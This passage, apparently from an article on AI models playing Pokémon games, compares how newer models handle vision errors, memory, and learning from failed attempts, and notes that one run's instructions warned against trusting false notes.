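Some failures have largely disappeared in the strongest models. Opus 4.7 could see the switches that had delayed earlier versions for months, and it imagined things near its goal less often. A later Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the detailed map that Gemini 2.5 Pro had relied on. Without a refined harness, models from three companies struggled to leave the first bedroom in 2025, while Fable 5 won a badge using screenshots and its own notes.

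Models continue to make some vision errors. Zhang, cited by Karten and colleagues, compared two Gemini models on Pokémon Crystal and found that these errors remained a major cause of failure even though reasoning had improved. Opus 4.7 still mistook a door for a conveyor belt.

Other problems have persisted despite better eyesight and tools. Fable 5 went back to test walls it should have remembered and took detours qingze thinks a child would avoid. The models in Fujinuma and colleagues' experiment kept using slow solutions even though they had no pictures to misread and could see the result of every attempt. These newer models recover more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but they still have trouble using evidence from past attempts to change what they do next.

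It is harder to say whether newer models still trust false notes or blame the game. The log of Fable 5's run shows steady progress, but its instructions included warnings against both mistakes. To find out whether the model would avoid these mistakes on its own, someone would have to run it again without the warnings.
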